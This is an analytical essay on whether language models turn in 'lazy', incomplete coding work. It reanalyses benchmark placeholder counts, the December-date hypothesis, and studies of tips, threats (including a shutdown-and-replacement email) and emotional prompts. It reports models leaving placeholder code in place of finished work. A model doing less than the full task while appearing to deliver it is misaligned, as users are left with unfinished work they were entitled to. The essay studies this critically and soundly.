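Aider's main benchmark now consists of 225 Exercism exercises in six programming languages. Aider's instructions for running it describe pass rates as the key statistics, but each record still includes a count of "lazy comments". The counts on Aider's leaderboard are low. OpenAI's GPT-5, which Aider tested in August 2025, had 3 at high reasoning effort, 0 at medium and 1 at low. OpenAI's o3 had 2 at its default setting and 0 at high. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 had none.

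Raising GPT-5's effort setting from low to high increased its score from 81.3% to 88.0%, but the change in placeholders was too small to explain any of the gain. Edits in the wrong format were far more common than placeholders, appearing in 30 exercises at low effort and 19 at high. The higher setting seems to have improved the model's accuracy, since there was hardly any placeholder code to remove.

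Most of these exercises are short, which limits what we can conclude from the low counts. Even GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders in only two or three of the 133 older exercises, or about 2%. At that rate, a model would leave placeholders in about four of 225 exercises, not many more than GPT-5's three. Several models left none, which suggests an improvement, but a current model could do the same on this benchmark and still abbreviate a 300-line function.

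The ranking of edit formats has since changed. In *Diff-XYZ*, Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) gave models the old and new versions of 1,000 real code changes, asked them to write the edit that turns one into the other, and checked whether applying it reproduced the new version. GPT-4o succeeded in 41% of cases with standard unified diffs and 73% with search/replace blocks, and GPT-4.1 succeeded in 81% and 95%. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in the family, did better with unified diffs (50%) than with search/replace (7%).

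Because the finished code is already in the prompt, this test measures whether a model can express an edit correctly, with little chance for it to leave work undone. The results don't contradict Gauthier's, which came from another model and reflected both incorrect edits and unfinished work. They show that the best format depends on the model, and they lend some support to the explanation based on familiarity. When the system prompt didn't describe unified diffs, GPT-4.1 often wrote edits in an OpenAI format it had learned in training. Its success rate was 34% without the description and 76% with it.

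Refactoring benchmarks from 2026 are broader than Aider's and have different aims. *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for covering too few kinds of refactoring and giving models too little of the surrounding project. Both criticisms apply to Aider's test, which asks for one kind of change in one file at a time. *CodeTaste* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Codex already reaches 75% on SWE-Refactor, and examines whether a model can decide for itself which refactoring a program needs. *SWE-Bench ProMax*, from August 2026, has 170 tasks in seven languages that require coordinated changes across many files, and uses test suites reviewed by hand.

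A placeholder would usually make a program fail such tests, but the score would not distinguish it from other failures. There no longer seems to be a benchmark specifically for omitted code, and there appears to be no published count of placeholder comments for 2026 models. The lack of such measurements may mean that developers now rarely encounter the problem, but nobody has rerun Gauthier's 89 tasks on current models to check.

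*Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, a post about the benchmark SlopCodeBench, uses "lazy" for a different habit: agents copying existing code instead of reorganizing it. The benchmark has 20 problems divided into 93 checkpoints, and at each checkpoint the agent must extend the program it has already written. Nearly 25% of the code from the Chinese model GLM-4.7 was duplicated, compared with about 9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had the lowest share.

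In one problem, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a 65-line function to read numbers in a circuit description. At the next checkpoint, it also needed to accept unknown values, and it wrote a 75-line near-copy when adding an option to the first function would have been enough. It never merged the two, although the file grew from 627 to 5,204 lines over the problem's eight checkpoints.

This is poor workmanship, but a different fault from placeholder code, because the agent wrote more code than it needed and the next programmer has to maintain both copies. The prompt asked the agents only to solve the problem and did not mention tidiness. Calling this low effort in the sense used here would require evidence that the same agent reorganizes its code under another prompt, and the post reports results for only this one.

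## Whether GPT-4 Turbo wrote less when told it was December

Gauthier found that the edit format changed how much of a task GPT-4 Turbo finished. In December 2023, some ChatGPT users suggested that the date did too. ChatGPT's system prompt includes the current date, and complaints about unfinished answers had grown towards the end of the year. Science Times (2023) reported that one user, Mike Swoopskee, suggested the model had learned from its training data that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year. Users called this the winter break hypothesis.

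If people write shorter or less complete emails, forum answers and code in December than in May, a model trained on that text could be slightly more likely to give shorter answers when a conversation starts with a December date. Matei Zaharia, who worked on the July study of GPT-4's changes, told CIO Dive that December training text might be less detailed, but he cited no measurements.

### Lynch's test

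Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the idea on 11 December. Through the API, he asked GPT-4 Turbo to write code for a machine learning task without using ready-made libraries. He collected 477 answers with a system prompt that gave the month as May and 477 with one that gave it as December. In his post, which Willison quotes, Lynch reported an average length of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December (t-test, p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷).

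Lynch's post gives no unit for the answer lengths, but they must be in characters, because GPT-4 Turbo could write at most 4,096 tokens in one answer. The December answers were 212 characters shorter on average, about 5%.

A t-test compares the gap between two averages with the gap that random variation would usually produce. With two groups of n answers and a standard deviation of s, the test statistic is:

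t = difference in means / (s × √(2/n))

Lynch's p-value corresponds to a t of about 5.2, which with n = 477 implies a standard deviation s of about 630 characters. The 212-character gap is therefore a standardised effect of about 0.34. If the lengths were roughly normal, a randomly chosen May answer would be longer than a randomly chosen December answer about 59% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 130 to 290 characters, or 3 to 7% of an answer's length.

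Sampling alone would produce a gap this large only about twice in ten million attempts, though Zaharia thought the difference was small enough that it "could well just be due to chance". A flaw in the procedure is therefore a better reason for doubt. For example, if Lynch ran all the May calls before the December calls, any change at OpenAI in between would look like an effect of the month. He doesn't give the order in his post.

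The length of a model's answers can change from one day to the next. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers sent Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 the same questions every day for at least four weeks from 13 September 2026. They also asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. It usually answered January 2026. On six days it answered the end of August, and on those days its comments averaged 82.5 characters instead of 71.0. That is a difference of about 16%, three times as large as Lynch's. On 22 September, which fell between those days, it answered January again and its comments returned to their usual length. Anthropic was probably serving a different model version or system prompt on the six days.

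### Arawjo's replication

On 12 December, Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, wrote that he "still can't reproduce at N=240". He had also run a Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether data fit a normal distribution (the bell curve), and found that the answer lengths did not. He argued that a t-test was therefore not valid for comparing the averages, and concluded that ChatGPT had no "seasonal affective disorder". Van der Watt (2023) reports in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* that Arawjo also ran a test suited to such data and found no difference.

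The objection about normality is weak. A t-test on large samples needs the average length to be roughly normal across repeated samples, but the individual lengths don't have to be normal. If the lengths were as lopsided as an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2 (a normal distribution has 0), the average of 477 of them would have a skewness of only 2/√477, or about 0.09. Most of that would cancel when Lynch subtracted one month's average from the other's. A few enormous answers could still distort the result, but the token limit rules them out. The Shapiro-Wilk test becomes more sensitive as the sample grows, so with hundreds of answers it can flag departures from normality that are too small to matter.

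Even if the objection to the t-test had been sound, it would only have left the question open. Arawjo's own data, in which he found no difference, are stronger evidence against the effect, but how much they count depends on how many answers he collected. The table gives the chance that a t-test at the usual 5% threshold would detect a gap of the size Lynch reported, and the chance that it would detect one at the low end of his confidence interval. Both columns assume that answer lengths vary as much as they did in Lynch's data.

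| Answers per month | Chance of detecting a gap of 212 characters | Chance of detecting a gap of 132 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56% | 26% |
| 120 | 74% | 36% |
| 240 | 96% | 63% |
| 477 | over 99% | 90% |

Arawjo's post doesn't specify whether he had 240 answers per month or in total. If 240 was the total, he had 120 per month and about a one in four chance of missing the effect that Lynch reported. If he had 240 per month, the chance was about one in 25.

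*Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, the Ximalaya Technology Team's summary of the online discussion, describes an unnamed user who tried to replicate the result in ChainForge, a tool for testing prompts. The user collected 80 answers per month and got p ≈ 0.089. This was probably Arawjo's first attempt, since he created ChainForge and wrote that he "still" couldn't reproduce the result. If he counted the same way both times, the 240 answers in his later test were also per month, which would make that test fairly strong evidence against a gap of 212 characters.

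A null result would be weaker evidence against a smaller gap. People share results because they are striking, and striking results tend to overstate the true effect, so a real gap might well have been nearer 130 characters than 212. Even with 240 answers per month, Arawjo would have missed a 130-character gap more than a third of the time. The choice of test probably made little difference. The Mann-Whitney test, the usual alternative to a t-test, ranks the answers by length and compares the ranks. If every December answer were shorter by a similar amount, it would need at most about 16% more data than a t-test to detect the gap.

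Reports of other attempts to reproduce the result add little evidence. TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* and TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* each mention a successful reproduction, but neither says who did it or gives figures. CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing the result. Lynch may have found a small real difference for his prompt, but the evidence is one large test that nobody is known to have repeated at the same size.

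### What a successful replication would have left open

Lynch asked for the same program 954 times, which gives a precise estimate of the date's effect on one prompt but hardly any information about others. A December date might shorten this program and lengthen an essay, and finding out would require a test with many prompts.

He also compared only two months. Any change to a system prompt slightly alters the model's probabilities, and with enough answers even a tiny change in average length becomes statistically significant. A gap between May and December could therefore come from the change in wording rather than from holidays. If the hypothesis is right, answers should be shorter in December than in most other months, and perhaps also in August, when many people take time off. Testing that would require all twelve months and several ways of writing each date.

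Length is also a poor measure of effort, because a complete program can be shorter than one with a placeholder where its main function should be. The missing 212 characters might have been code, comments or a closing explanation. Gauthier's refactoring test avoids this problem because it checks whether the code is there.

The average lengths don't show whether the December prompt shortened every answer slightly or a few answers a lot. If it shortened every answer by about the same amount, a program of just over a hundred lines would lose about five, at 40 characters per line. Few users would notice that, and the complaints described much larger losses, such as missing functions and three-line tables. The averages would be the same if the prompt had cut one answer in ten to half its length and left the others alone, but users would notice the halved answers. Counting placeholder comments in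 the 954 answers would help distinguish these cases, but Lynch reported only length.

The date doesn't explain the complaints well. They began in November, a month that Lynch didn't test, and Gauthier still judged GPT-4 Turbo lazy in April 2024. A December effect could still have added to the problem.

### Date effects in newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of Lynch's test on a newer model. Two groups studied dates in prompts in 2026, but for a different reason. Many models come with a chat template (code that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads), and many templates insert the current date. A researcher who runs the same benchmark on two days may therefore send two different prompts without knowing it.

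Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, gave nine open models every date of 2024 and measured their accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the median correlation between the date and accuracy was 0.02, so accuracy did not generally rise or fall over the year. This correlation could miss a dip confined to December, so a comparison between models is more useful here. If models learned a December habit from human writing, several of them should get worse on the same dates, because they learned from similar text. But a given date moved two models' accuracy in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would produce.

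That counts against a shared seasonal pattern in accuracy, but the model answered each question with a single letter, so its answers could not get shorter. The date mattered more on longer tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points on multiple choice and 7.8 points on grade-school mathematics problems solved step by step. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report whether the bad dates on the longer tasks fell in any particular month. They also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on multiple-choice questions from 3 to 9 December 2025, and its accuracy varied by up to 4%, but they had no other month for comparison.

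*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) measured the length of answers from six open models on four benchmarks, including one for coding, with nine dates between 2024 and 2026. The models used greedy decoding, so the same question and date always produced the same text. Changing the date altered the length of an answer by an average of 5% for Mistral's model and 27% for SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face.

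These figures don't confirm Lynch's result, because they count longer and shorter answers alike and so don't show that any date made answers shorter overall. They are also about as large as ordinary variation between answers, so changing the date seems to affect length much as rerunning the same prompt would. With the spread implied by Lynch's data, two answers to the same May prompt would typically differ in length by about 17%.

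One of their examples shows how arbitrary the date's effect can be. They asked Meta's Llama 3.2 3B to solve an equation in a number system where 2 counts as 0. It treated 2 as different from 0 and answered wrongly when the date was 10 February 2025, but replaced 2 with 0 and answered correctly when the date was 12 February.

The closest result to a seasonal effect was also in the Llama models, whose output depended more on the month than on the year or the day. Measured against a July date, January dates shifted Llama 3.2 3B's probabilities five times as much as a typical date did, and December dates about twice as much. Most of the dates with the largest shifts fell in mid-December or mid-January. On two of the four benchmarks, the model's accuracy was a few points lower on average with these dates, but none of the drops was statistically significant.

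Holidays are only one possible reason for this. Llama's template lists the model's knowledge cutoff, December 2023, just above the current date, so December and January dates may stand out because they are close to that month. January is also as far from the July baseline as a month can be. Zahran and colleagues could not separate these two explanations without a second baseline date. In Mistral's model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the year mattered more than the month.

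## Promised tips and threats

Some users promised GPT-4 Turbo money to get fuller answers. The idea began as a joke on 28 November 2023, when the programmer Theia Vogel posted on X about ChatGPT requesting a tip for checking some code and asked how much to give. Another user, Abram Jackson, wondered whether a tip would improve the answers, and Mauran reports in *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'* that Vogel tried it.

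Vogel asked for code in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, for a simple convnet, a kind of neural network often used on images. One version of the request ended with "I won't tip, by the way", another offered $20 "for a perfect solution", and a third offered $200. Vogel collected five answers to each version, averaged their lengths and announced on 1 December that tipping worked. According to CryptoRank, answers were 11% longer than average with the $200 offer, 6% longer with the $20 offer and 2% shorter with the refusal to tip. The baseline is presumably the length of answers to a request that didn't mention tips, since the three figures don't average to zero.

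### What five answers can show

In Rob Lynch's test of December dates, the lengths of the answers to one coding prompt had a standard deviation of about 15% of their average. If Vogel's answers varied about as much, the difference between two averages of five answers would have a standard error of about 9%. The 95% interval around the 11% gain would then run from 7% shorter to 29% longer. Vogel would have needed about 30 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 11%, and more than 90 for a difference of 6%.

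The four averages rose in the order expected if tips help, which would happen by chance one time in 24. That order is slightly better evidence than the gap between any two averages. But Vogel's result, like Lynch's, probably spread because it was striking, so it may overstate any true effect.

Vogel's test also measured only length. A longer program isn't necessarily more accurate, though Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* reported the result as a gain in accuracy. Vogel attributed the extra length to more detail and information in the answers. ChatGPT didn't mention the tip until Vogel brought it up, and then declined it, so the extra text wasn't about the tip. The tip would have addressed low effort only if the extra text included code that GPT-4 Turbo would otherwise have left as a placeholder, but the text could also have been a longer explanation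 of code that was already complete.

### Stories of exactly 200 characters

Asking for an exact length avoids rewarding an answer just for being longer. In February 2024 a blogger asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, for a story of exactly 200 characters about AI, Taylor Swift, McDonald's and beach volleyball. This is hard for a chat model because it writes in tokens of varying length and can't count characters as it goes. Without a limit, the stories averaged 1,834 characters.

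The blogger generated 100 stories for each of many incentives, including a $500 tip, a $100,000 bonus, world peace, a $1,000 fine and death. Each incentive's score was the average squared distance from 200 characters. Squaring gives very long stories so much weight that a single one could change the ranking. One story of 1,000 characters adds 6,400 to the average, as much as if all 100 stories had missed the target by 80 characters. Such outliers may be why tips of $500 and $100,000 beat no tip while a $1,000 tip raised the average length.

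The blogger also compared the distribution of story lengths with and without each incentive, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The blogger then tried 100 combinations of a reward and a penalty with 30 stories each, and reran the six best with 200 stories each. The stories in the rerun were closer to 200 characters on average than those without incentives. This is some evidence for an effect, because the rerun used new stories, but most of these differences were not significant either.

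In a test of quality, GPT-4 Turbo wrote one news article for each combination of reward and penalty, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that an editor would accept the article without changes. No reward or penalty stood out, and one of the highest scores went to an article written with no incentive. With only one article per combination, ordinary variation between answers could hide a moderate effect. The blogger suspected that tips had some effect but called the evidence inconclusive.

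### Tips on classification tasks

Tips and threats can be tested more cleanly on tasks with known answers. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, cite Vogel's post as the inspiration for their tipping prompts. They used 11 tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic, whether a film review is positive or whether a sentence is grammatical, and collected 11,000 answers for each prompt. They set the temperature to 0, so differences in the answers came almost entirely from the wording of the prompts.

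The tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo and three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The number in each Llama model's name is its parameter count in billions. The table shows the share of correct answers with each sentence added to the prompt.

| Sentence added | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| "I won't tip" | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
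| $1 tip | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| $10 tip | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| $100 tip | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| $1000 tip | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

Promised tips barely changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy. The smallest Llama model gained about 10 points when the prompt promised a tip of $1 to $100, but it also gained nearly 8 points when Salinas and Morstatter rephrased the question as a command. It seems to have been sensitive to any change in wording, so its gain from tips is weak evidence that money in particular helped.

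Salinas and Morstatter conclude that larger models are more robust to irrelevant words, which fits the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo but not for the largest Llama. The largest Llama's accuracy fell with every increase in the promised tip, and at $1000 it was 8 points below where it started. All three Llama models were less accurate when promised $1000 than when promised $1, which shouldn't happen if a promise of money makes models try harder.

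A model's accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many of its answers change. When Salinas and Morstatter added one space to the end of the prompt, more than 500 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 11,000 answers changed, but its accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.4%, a net loss of about 22 correct answers. A user who compares two answers, one with a tip and one without, could easily see a difference that the tip didn't cause.

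Sondos Bsharat and colleagues had recommended tips as one of several prompting principles, and reported large improvements when people rated the answers. Salinas and Morstatter found much smaller effects for tips, except in the smallest Llama. Both findings can be right, because people who rate open-ended answers may reward extra detail, whereas only the correct label counts in a classification task.

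### The Wharton study

The most thorough test came from a Wharton School team that included Ethan Mollick, who had reported GPT-4's unfinished code in 2023. Their paper, *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), tested threats as well as tips, partly in response to Google co-founder Sergey Brin's remark that "models tend to do better if you threaten them".

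The researchers tested five models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the relevant field score 65% on it, and skilled non-experts score 34% even with access to the web. The other set was 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt at a temperature of 1.0, giving 4,950 answers per model and prompt on GPQA and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro.

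The baseline prompt had no addition. The eight variants were:

- a tip of $1,000
- a tip of a trillion dollars
- a threat to kick a puppy
- a threat to punch the model
- a threat to report it to HR
- a statement that the question was important for the user's career, an appeal like those in the earlier EmotionPrompt study
- an email saying that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials
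- a story in which the model needed money for its mother's cancer treatment and would receive $1 billion for a good job

The table shows how many of the eight variants differed significantly from the baseline for each model.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 1 |
| All five models | 5 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

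At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant differences in 40 comparisons. The totals of 5 and 10 are too high to dismiss as noise, but nearly all of those differences come from Google's two models. The three OpenAI models had one significant difference in 48 comparisons, when chance would produce two or three. This is good evidence that threats and tips make little difference to those models' accuracy on such questions.

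The Gemini results are probably a mixture of real effects and chance. The effects were mostly small and went in both directions. On GPQA, for example, the career prompt changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 6.5. Two of the larger effects can be explained without assuming that the model cares about rewards or punishment.

The email about shutting the model down lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on GPQA and sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro. Meincke and colleagues read the answers and found that the models had engaged with the email instead of answering the question. The email had a sender, a recipient and a subject line, so it looked like something to reply to. In the formula for splitting a pass rate, the threat reduced the share of questions attempted, and the result is weak evidence of how well the models would have done on the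 questions they skipped.

The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by almost 10 points, far more than the randomness of sampling could produce with 2,500 answers per prompt. Besides making an emotional appeal and offering a reward, the story tells the model that it is an expert at academic questions, that it should accomplish the task fully, and that its predecessor was killed for not validating its own work. A hint to check the work might raise a score without any mention of cancer or money. Testing each part separately would show which one mattered. Meincke and colleagues regard the gain as a quirk of one model, since no other model improved notably with any prompt.

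When a model answers each question many times, its score also depends on how the attempts are combined. Suppose a model gets every question right in 20 of its 25 attempts. Its average accuracy is 80%, but it scores 100% if a question counts as solved when most attempts are correct, and 0% if all 25 must be correct. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), by the same team, had argued that such choices greatly influence what people conclude about a model. A prompt that made the model slightly more consistent could greatly raise its score on one measure without changing its score on another.

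### Swings on single questions

Meincke and colleagues report large changes on individual questions, although the averages hardly moved. On GPQA, the largest improvement was 36 points and the largest decline was 28. On MMLU-Pro, the largest improvement was 28 points and the largest decline was 35. They attribute these changes to the prompts and conclude that nobody can predict which questions will benefit from which prompt.

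However, 25 attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model answers one question correctly. Suppose that its true rate is 50% with either prompt. The standard deviation of the difference between the two measured rates is:

√(0.5 × 0.5/25 + 0.5 × 0.5/25) ≈ 0.14, or 14 points

If all 198 GPQA questions were like this, the largest gain on any one question would average about 39 points even if the prompt had no effect. For example, the model might answer a question correctly in 9 of 25 attempts with the baseline prompt and 18 of 25 with the promise of a tip, a gain of 36 points.

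Scores on most questions vary less than this. At a true rate of 90% the standard deviation is about 8 points, and the score on a question that the model always gets right doesn't vary at all. But eight variants and five models give 7,920 comparisons on GPQA from which to pick the largest. Chance would therefore probably produce a gain of 36 points or more on one model's answers to one question somewhere in the study. Chance would also explain why nobody can predict which questions benefit.

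The reported 35-point fall complicates this argument, because with 25 attempts per prompt a model's score on a question can only change in steps of 4 points. Either some attempts are missing, or the figures are averages over several models. If they are averages over all five models, each rate is based on 125 attempts and the standard deviation is about 6 points. The largest gain that chance would produce on GPQA would then be closer to 20 points than to 36, so the biggest swings would be real.

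Meincke and colleagues' summary of their study doesn't compare the swings with what chance would produce. A simple check would be to rerun the questions with the largest changes and see whether the gains appear again, since gains due to luck should mostly disappear.

### Multiple choice and the work left out

The Wharton study tested whether threats and tips make models more accurate, whereas the complaints about GPT-4 Turbo were about unfinished work. A model that answers with a single letter could still reason less beforehand, but it can leave out very little of the answer itself.

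A tip could therefore lengthen a program, as Vogel claimed, without affecting GPQA scores. Gauthier's refactoring test is more relevant to that claim. In that test, a prompt that combined a $2000 tip with three other appeals lowered GPT-4 Turbo's scores.

### Tests on newer models

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models did eight tasks that economists give to people to measure effort, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Each model attempted each task 20 times per prompt. Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer and 68.1% when it said there was no payment.

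Each average is based on 3,680 attempts, so the true gain from the promise is unlikely to exceed about 3 points. The models also had room to improve on several tasks, so a ceiling doesn't explain the result. They solved 25% of the Sudokus and counted the zeros correctly 27% of the time. Telling the models that they were human participants made no difference.

Belotti and colleagues explain this by arguing that a language model has no effort to adjust, since every query triggers a fixed computation and the model is always at its maximum. That is true of each token but not of a whole answer, whose length can vary with the prompt and the effort setting, which they themselves set to "high" for models that allowed it. They also limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning, and counted longer answers as wrong. Even if a promise of money had made a model reason for longer, the limit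 would have prevented much of the benefit on a task such as Sudoku.

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a smaller test, found a possible gain from a fake-money incentive. Three models from xAI, Mistral and the Qwen family predicted whether other models would answer questions correctly. Their accuracy was 81.5% with the incentive and 79.1% without it (p = 0.089). All three models improved, by between 0.8 and 4.0 points, but there were only nine runs in each condition, so the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to several points.

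Like the Wharton study, these tests are limited by their short answers. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues used 1,305 open-ended and other tasks, including programming, creative writing and summarization, though they tested older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They put a sentence before each task, such as a promise of a $1000 reward for completing it, and another language model rated the results.

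The promise of $1000 raised the models' ratings of their own motivation and made them more likely to pick the task when they had a choice of two. It improved the work of some models but not others. Framing the money as a loss worked better than framing it as a gain for every model except Llama 3.1, and it consistently made answers longer. Among the larger tests, this one best supports Vogel's claim, but here too, a language model that rates "effort" may give higher marks to longer answers.

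Prompts that discouraged the models had clearer effects. When a sentence called the task meaningless, or too difficult for effort to matter, the answers became shorter and their ratings fell. The sentence about difficulty included the phrase "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less, so a model that follows instructions would write less whether or not rewards affect it.

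Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave open-ended tasks to seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations. Instead of money, they offered each model something it seemed to prefer. To find its preferences, they first had the model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and built a ranking that correctly predicted 94% of its other choices.

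The model then wrote entries for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three language models compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes. They preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain, and offering a preferred outcome did no better than offering nothing.

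The judges could detect better work when it occurred. Zhou and Ackerman also tested a direct appeal that stressed the importance of the competition and the need to perform well. The judges preferred entries with this appeal 76.8% of the time, and it produced a reliable gain in 25 of the 28 combinations. These entries were also longer, by about 17 words for essays and 66 for incident reports. Longer entries tended to win, so some of the gain may reflect the judges' preference for length, but the entries also scored higher on qualities such as the depth of an essay's argument.

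Promised outcomes mattered in one case, when the sponsor would fund something harmful. Judges then preferred the entry over one written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals. This is consistent with the model having learned to avoid helping harmful causes, and it shows that a consequence in the prompt can change the quality of the work.

Developers can also get more work from a model by describing the work they want. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* recommends reminding coding agents to keep going until the problem is solved, to look things up with tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each step. OpenAI reports that the three reminders together raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, by close to 20%. Asking for explicit planning raised the pass rate by 4% in its tests, so most of the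 gain probably came from the other two.

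## Emotional appeals and urgency

Users also tried to get fuller answers by telling the model how much the work mattered to them. Four months before GPT-4 Turbo came out, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* that adding emotional sentences to the end of a prompt improves a model's answers. They called the method EmotionPrompt and measured a 115% gain on BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks that were too hard for most language models of the time.

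The emotional appeals mostly raise the stakes or encourage the model, and none sets a deadline. Stakes and deadlines could have opposite effects. A person told that a report matters to a colleague's career may take more care over it, but a person told that it is due in five minutes will probably write less. Researchers have mostly tested the two separately.

### The EmotionPrompt experiment

Li and colleagues drew on psychological theories of motivation to write 11 sentences, including "This is very important to my career", "You'd better be sure" and "Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence". Not all of them are emotional. One asks only for a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a longer one adds an appeal about the user's career and a request for the main reasons for the answer.

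They added each sentence to the prompts for 45 tasks, most with 100 questions. Of the 45 tasks, 24 came from Instruction Induction, a set of simple tasks such as making a word plural, and 21 came from BIG-Bench. The six models were Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, Llama 2, BLOOM, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4. Each task had one prompt written by people and another written by APE, a program that uses a language model to write prompts.

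The table shows scores averaged over the six models. Instruction Induction scores are percentages of correct answers. On BIG-Bench, 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to human experts.

| Tasks | Prompt written by | No added sentence | Average of the 11 sentences | Best sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction | People | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction | APE | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 |
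| Instruction Induction, with five examples | People | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| Instruction Induction, with five examples | APE | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 |
| BIG-Bench | People | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| BIG-Bench | APE | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

The headline figure of 115% comes from the last column. It is the mean of two gains on BIG-Bench, where the best sentence raised the score by 17% with human-written prompts and by 213% with APE's prompts. The average sentence raised those scores by 4% and 118%. The paper's other headline figure, an 8% gain on Instruction Induction, is also the mean gain from the best sentences. The average sentence raised that score by about 2%.

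Even the average sentence more than doubled the score with APE's prompts, but only from 2.39 to 5.20 on a scale of 100, and about three quarters of that rise came from ChatGPT and GPT-4. With the best sentence added, APE's prompts still scored lower than human-written prompts with nothing added. The sentences seem to have partly made up for poor prompts, so someone who already writes clear requests should expect a much smaller gain.

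Reporting the best sentence also made the effect look more consistent. Li and colleagues wrote that EmotionPrompt improved results for all six models. On Instruction Induction with human-written prompts and no examples, the best sentence did improve results for all six. On average, though, the sentences raised scores for Vicuna, Llama 2 and ChatGPT and lowered them for Flan-T5, BLOOM and GPT-4. GPT-4's score fell from 80.75 to 78.96.

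The same thing happened on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The paper reports average improvements of 19% in truthfulness and 12% in informativeness across three models. These figures match the percentage-point gains from choosing the best sentence separately for each model and measure. For ChatGPT, the sentence that produced the most informative answers (94%) also produced the least truthful ones (61%), so no single sentence achieved both gains. Averaged over all 11 sentences, truthfulness rose by about 3 points and informativeness fell by about 5.

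Vicuna accounts for that fall. Its answers were informative 32% of the time without an emotional appeal and 5% of the time with one. Its truthfulness rose slightly, which is possible because an evasive answer contains nothing false. On this test, emotional appeals made Vicuna's answers less useful.

In the part of the study closest to the complaints about low effort, GPT-4 answered 30 open-ended questions with and without an emotional sentence in the prompt, and 106 people rated the answers from 1 to 5. Ratings for performance, truthfulness and responsibility were 10.9% higher on average with the emotional sentence. Li and colleagues also judged that these answers were better organized and had more supporting evidence.

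This supports the idea that an emotional appeal can draw out fuller answers, but the sample is smaller than the 106 raters suggest, because there was only one pair of answers per question. Having many raters reduces the noise from disagreement between them, but not the chance variation in GPT-4's answers. In at least one case, the plain prompt produced the longer answer and the emotional one produced only a list of key points.

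### How picking the best sentence inflates a gain

The best of several scores is usually higher than the true score, even when nothing has improved. Suppose that 11 sentences have no effect and that a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. A researcher tests each sentence on 100 questions. The standard deviation of each score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 points

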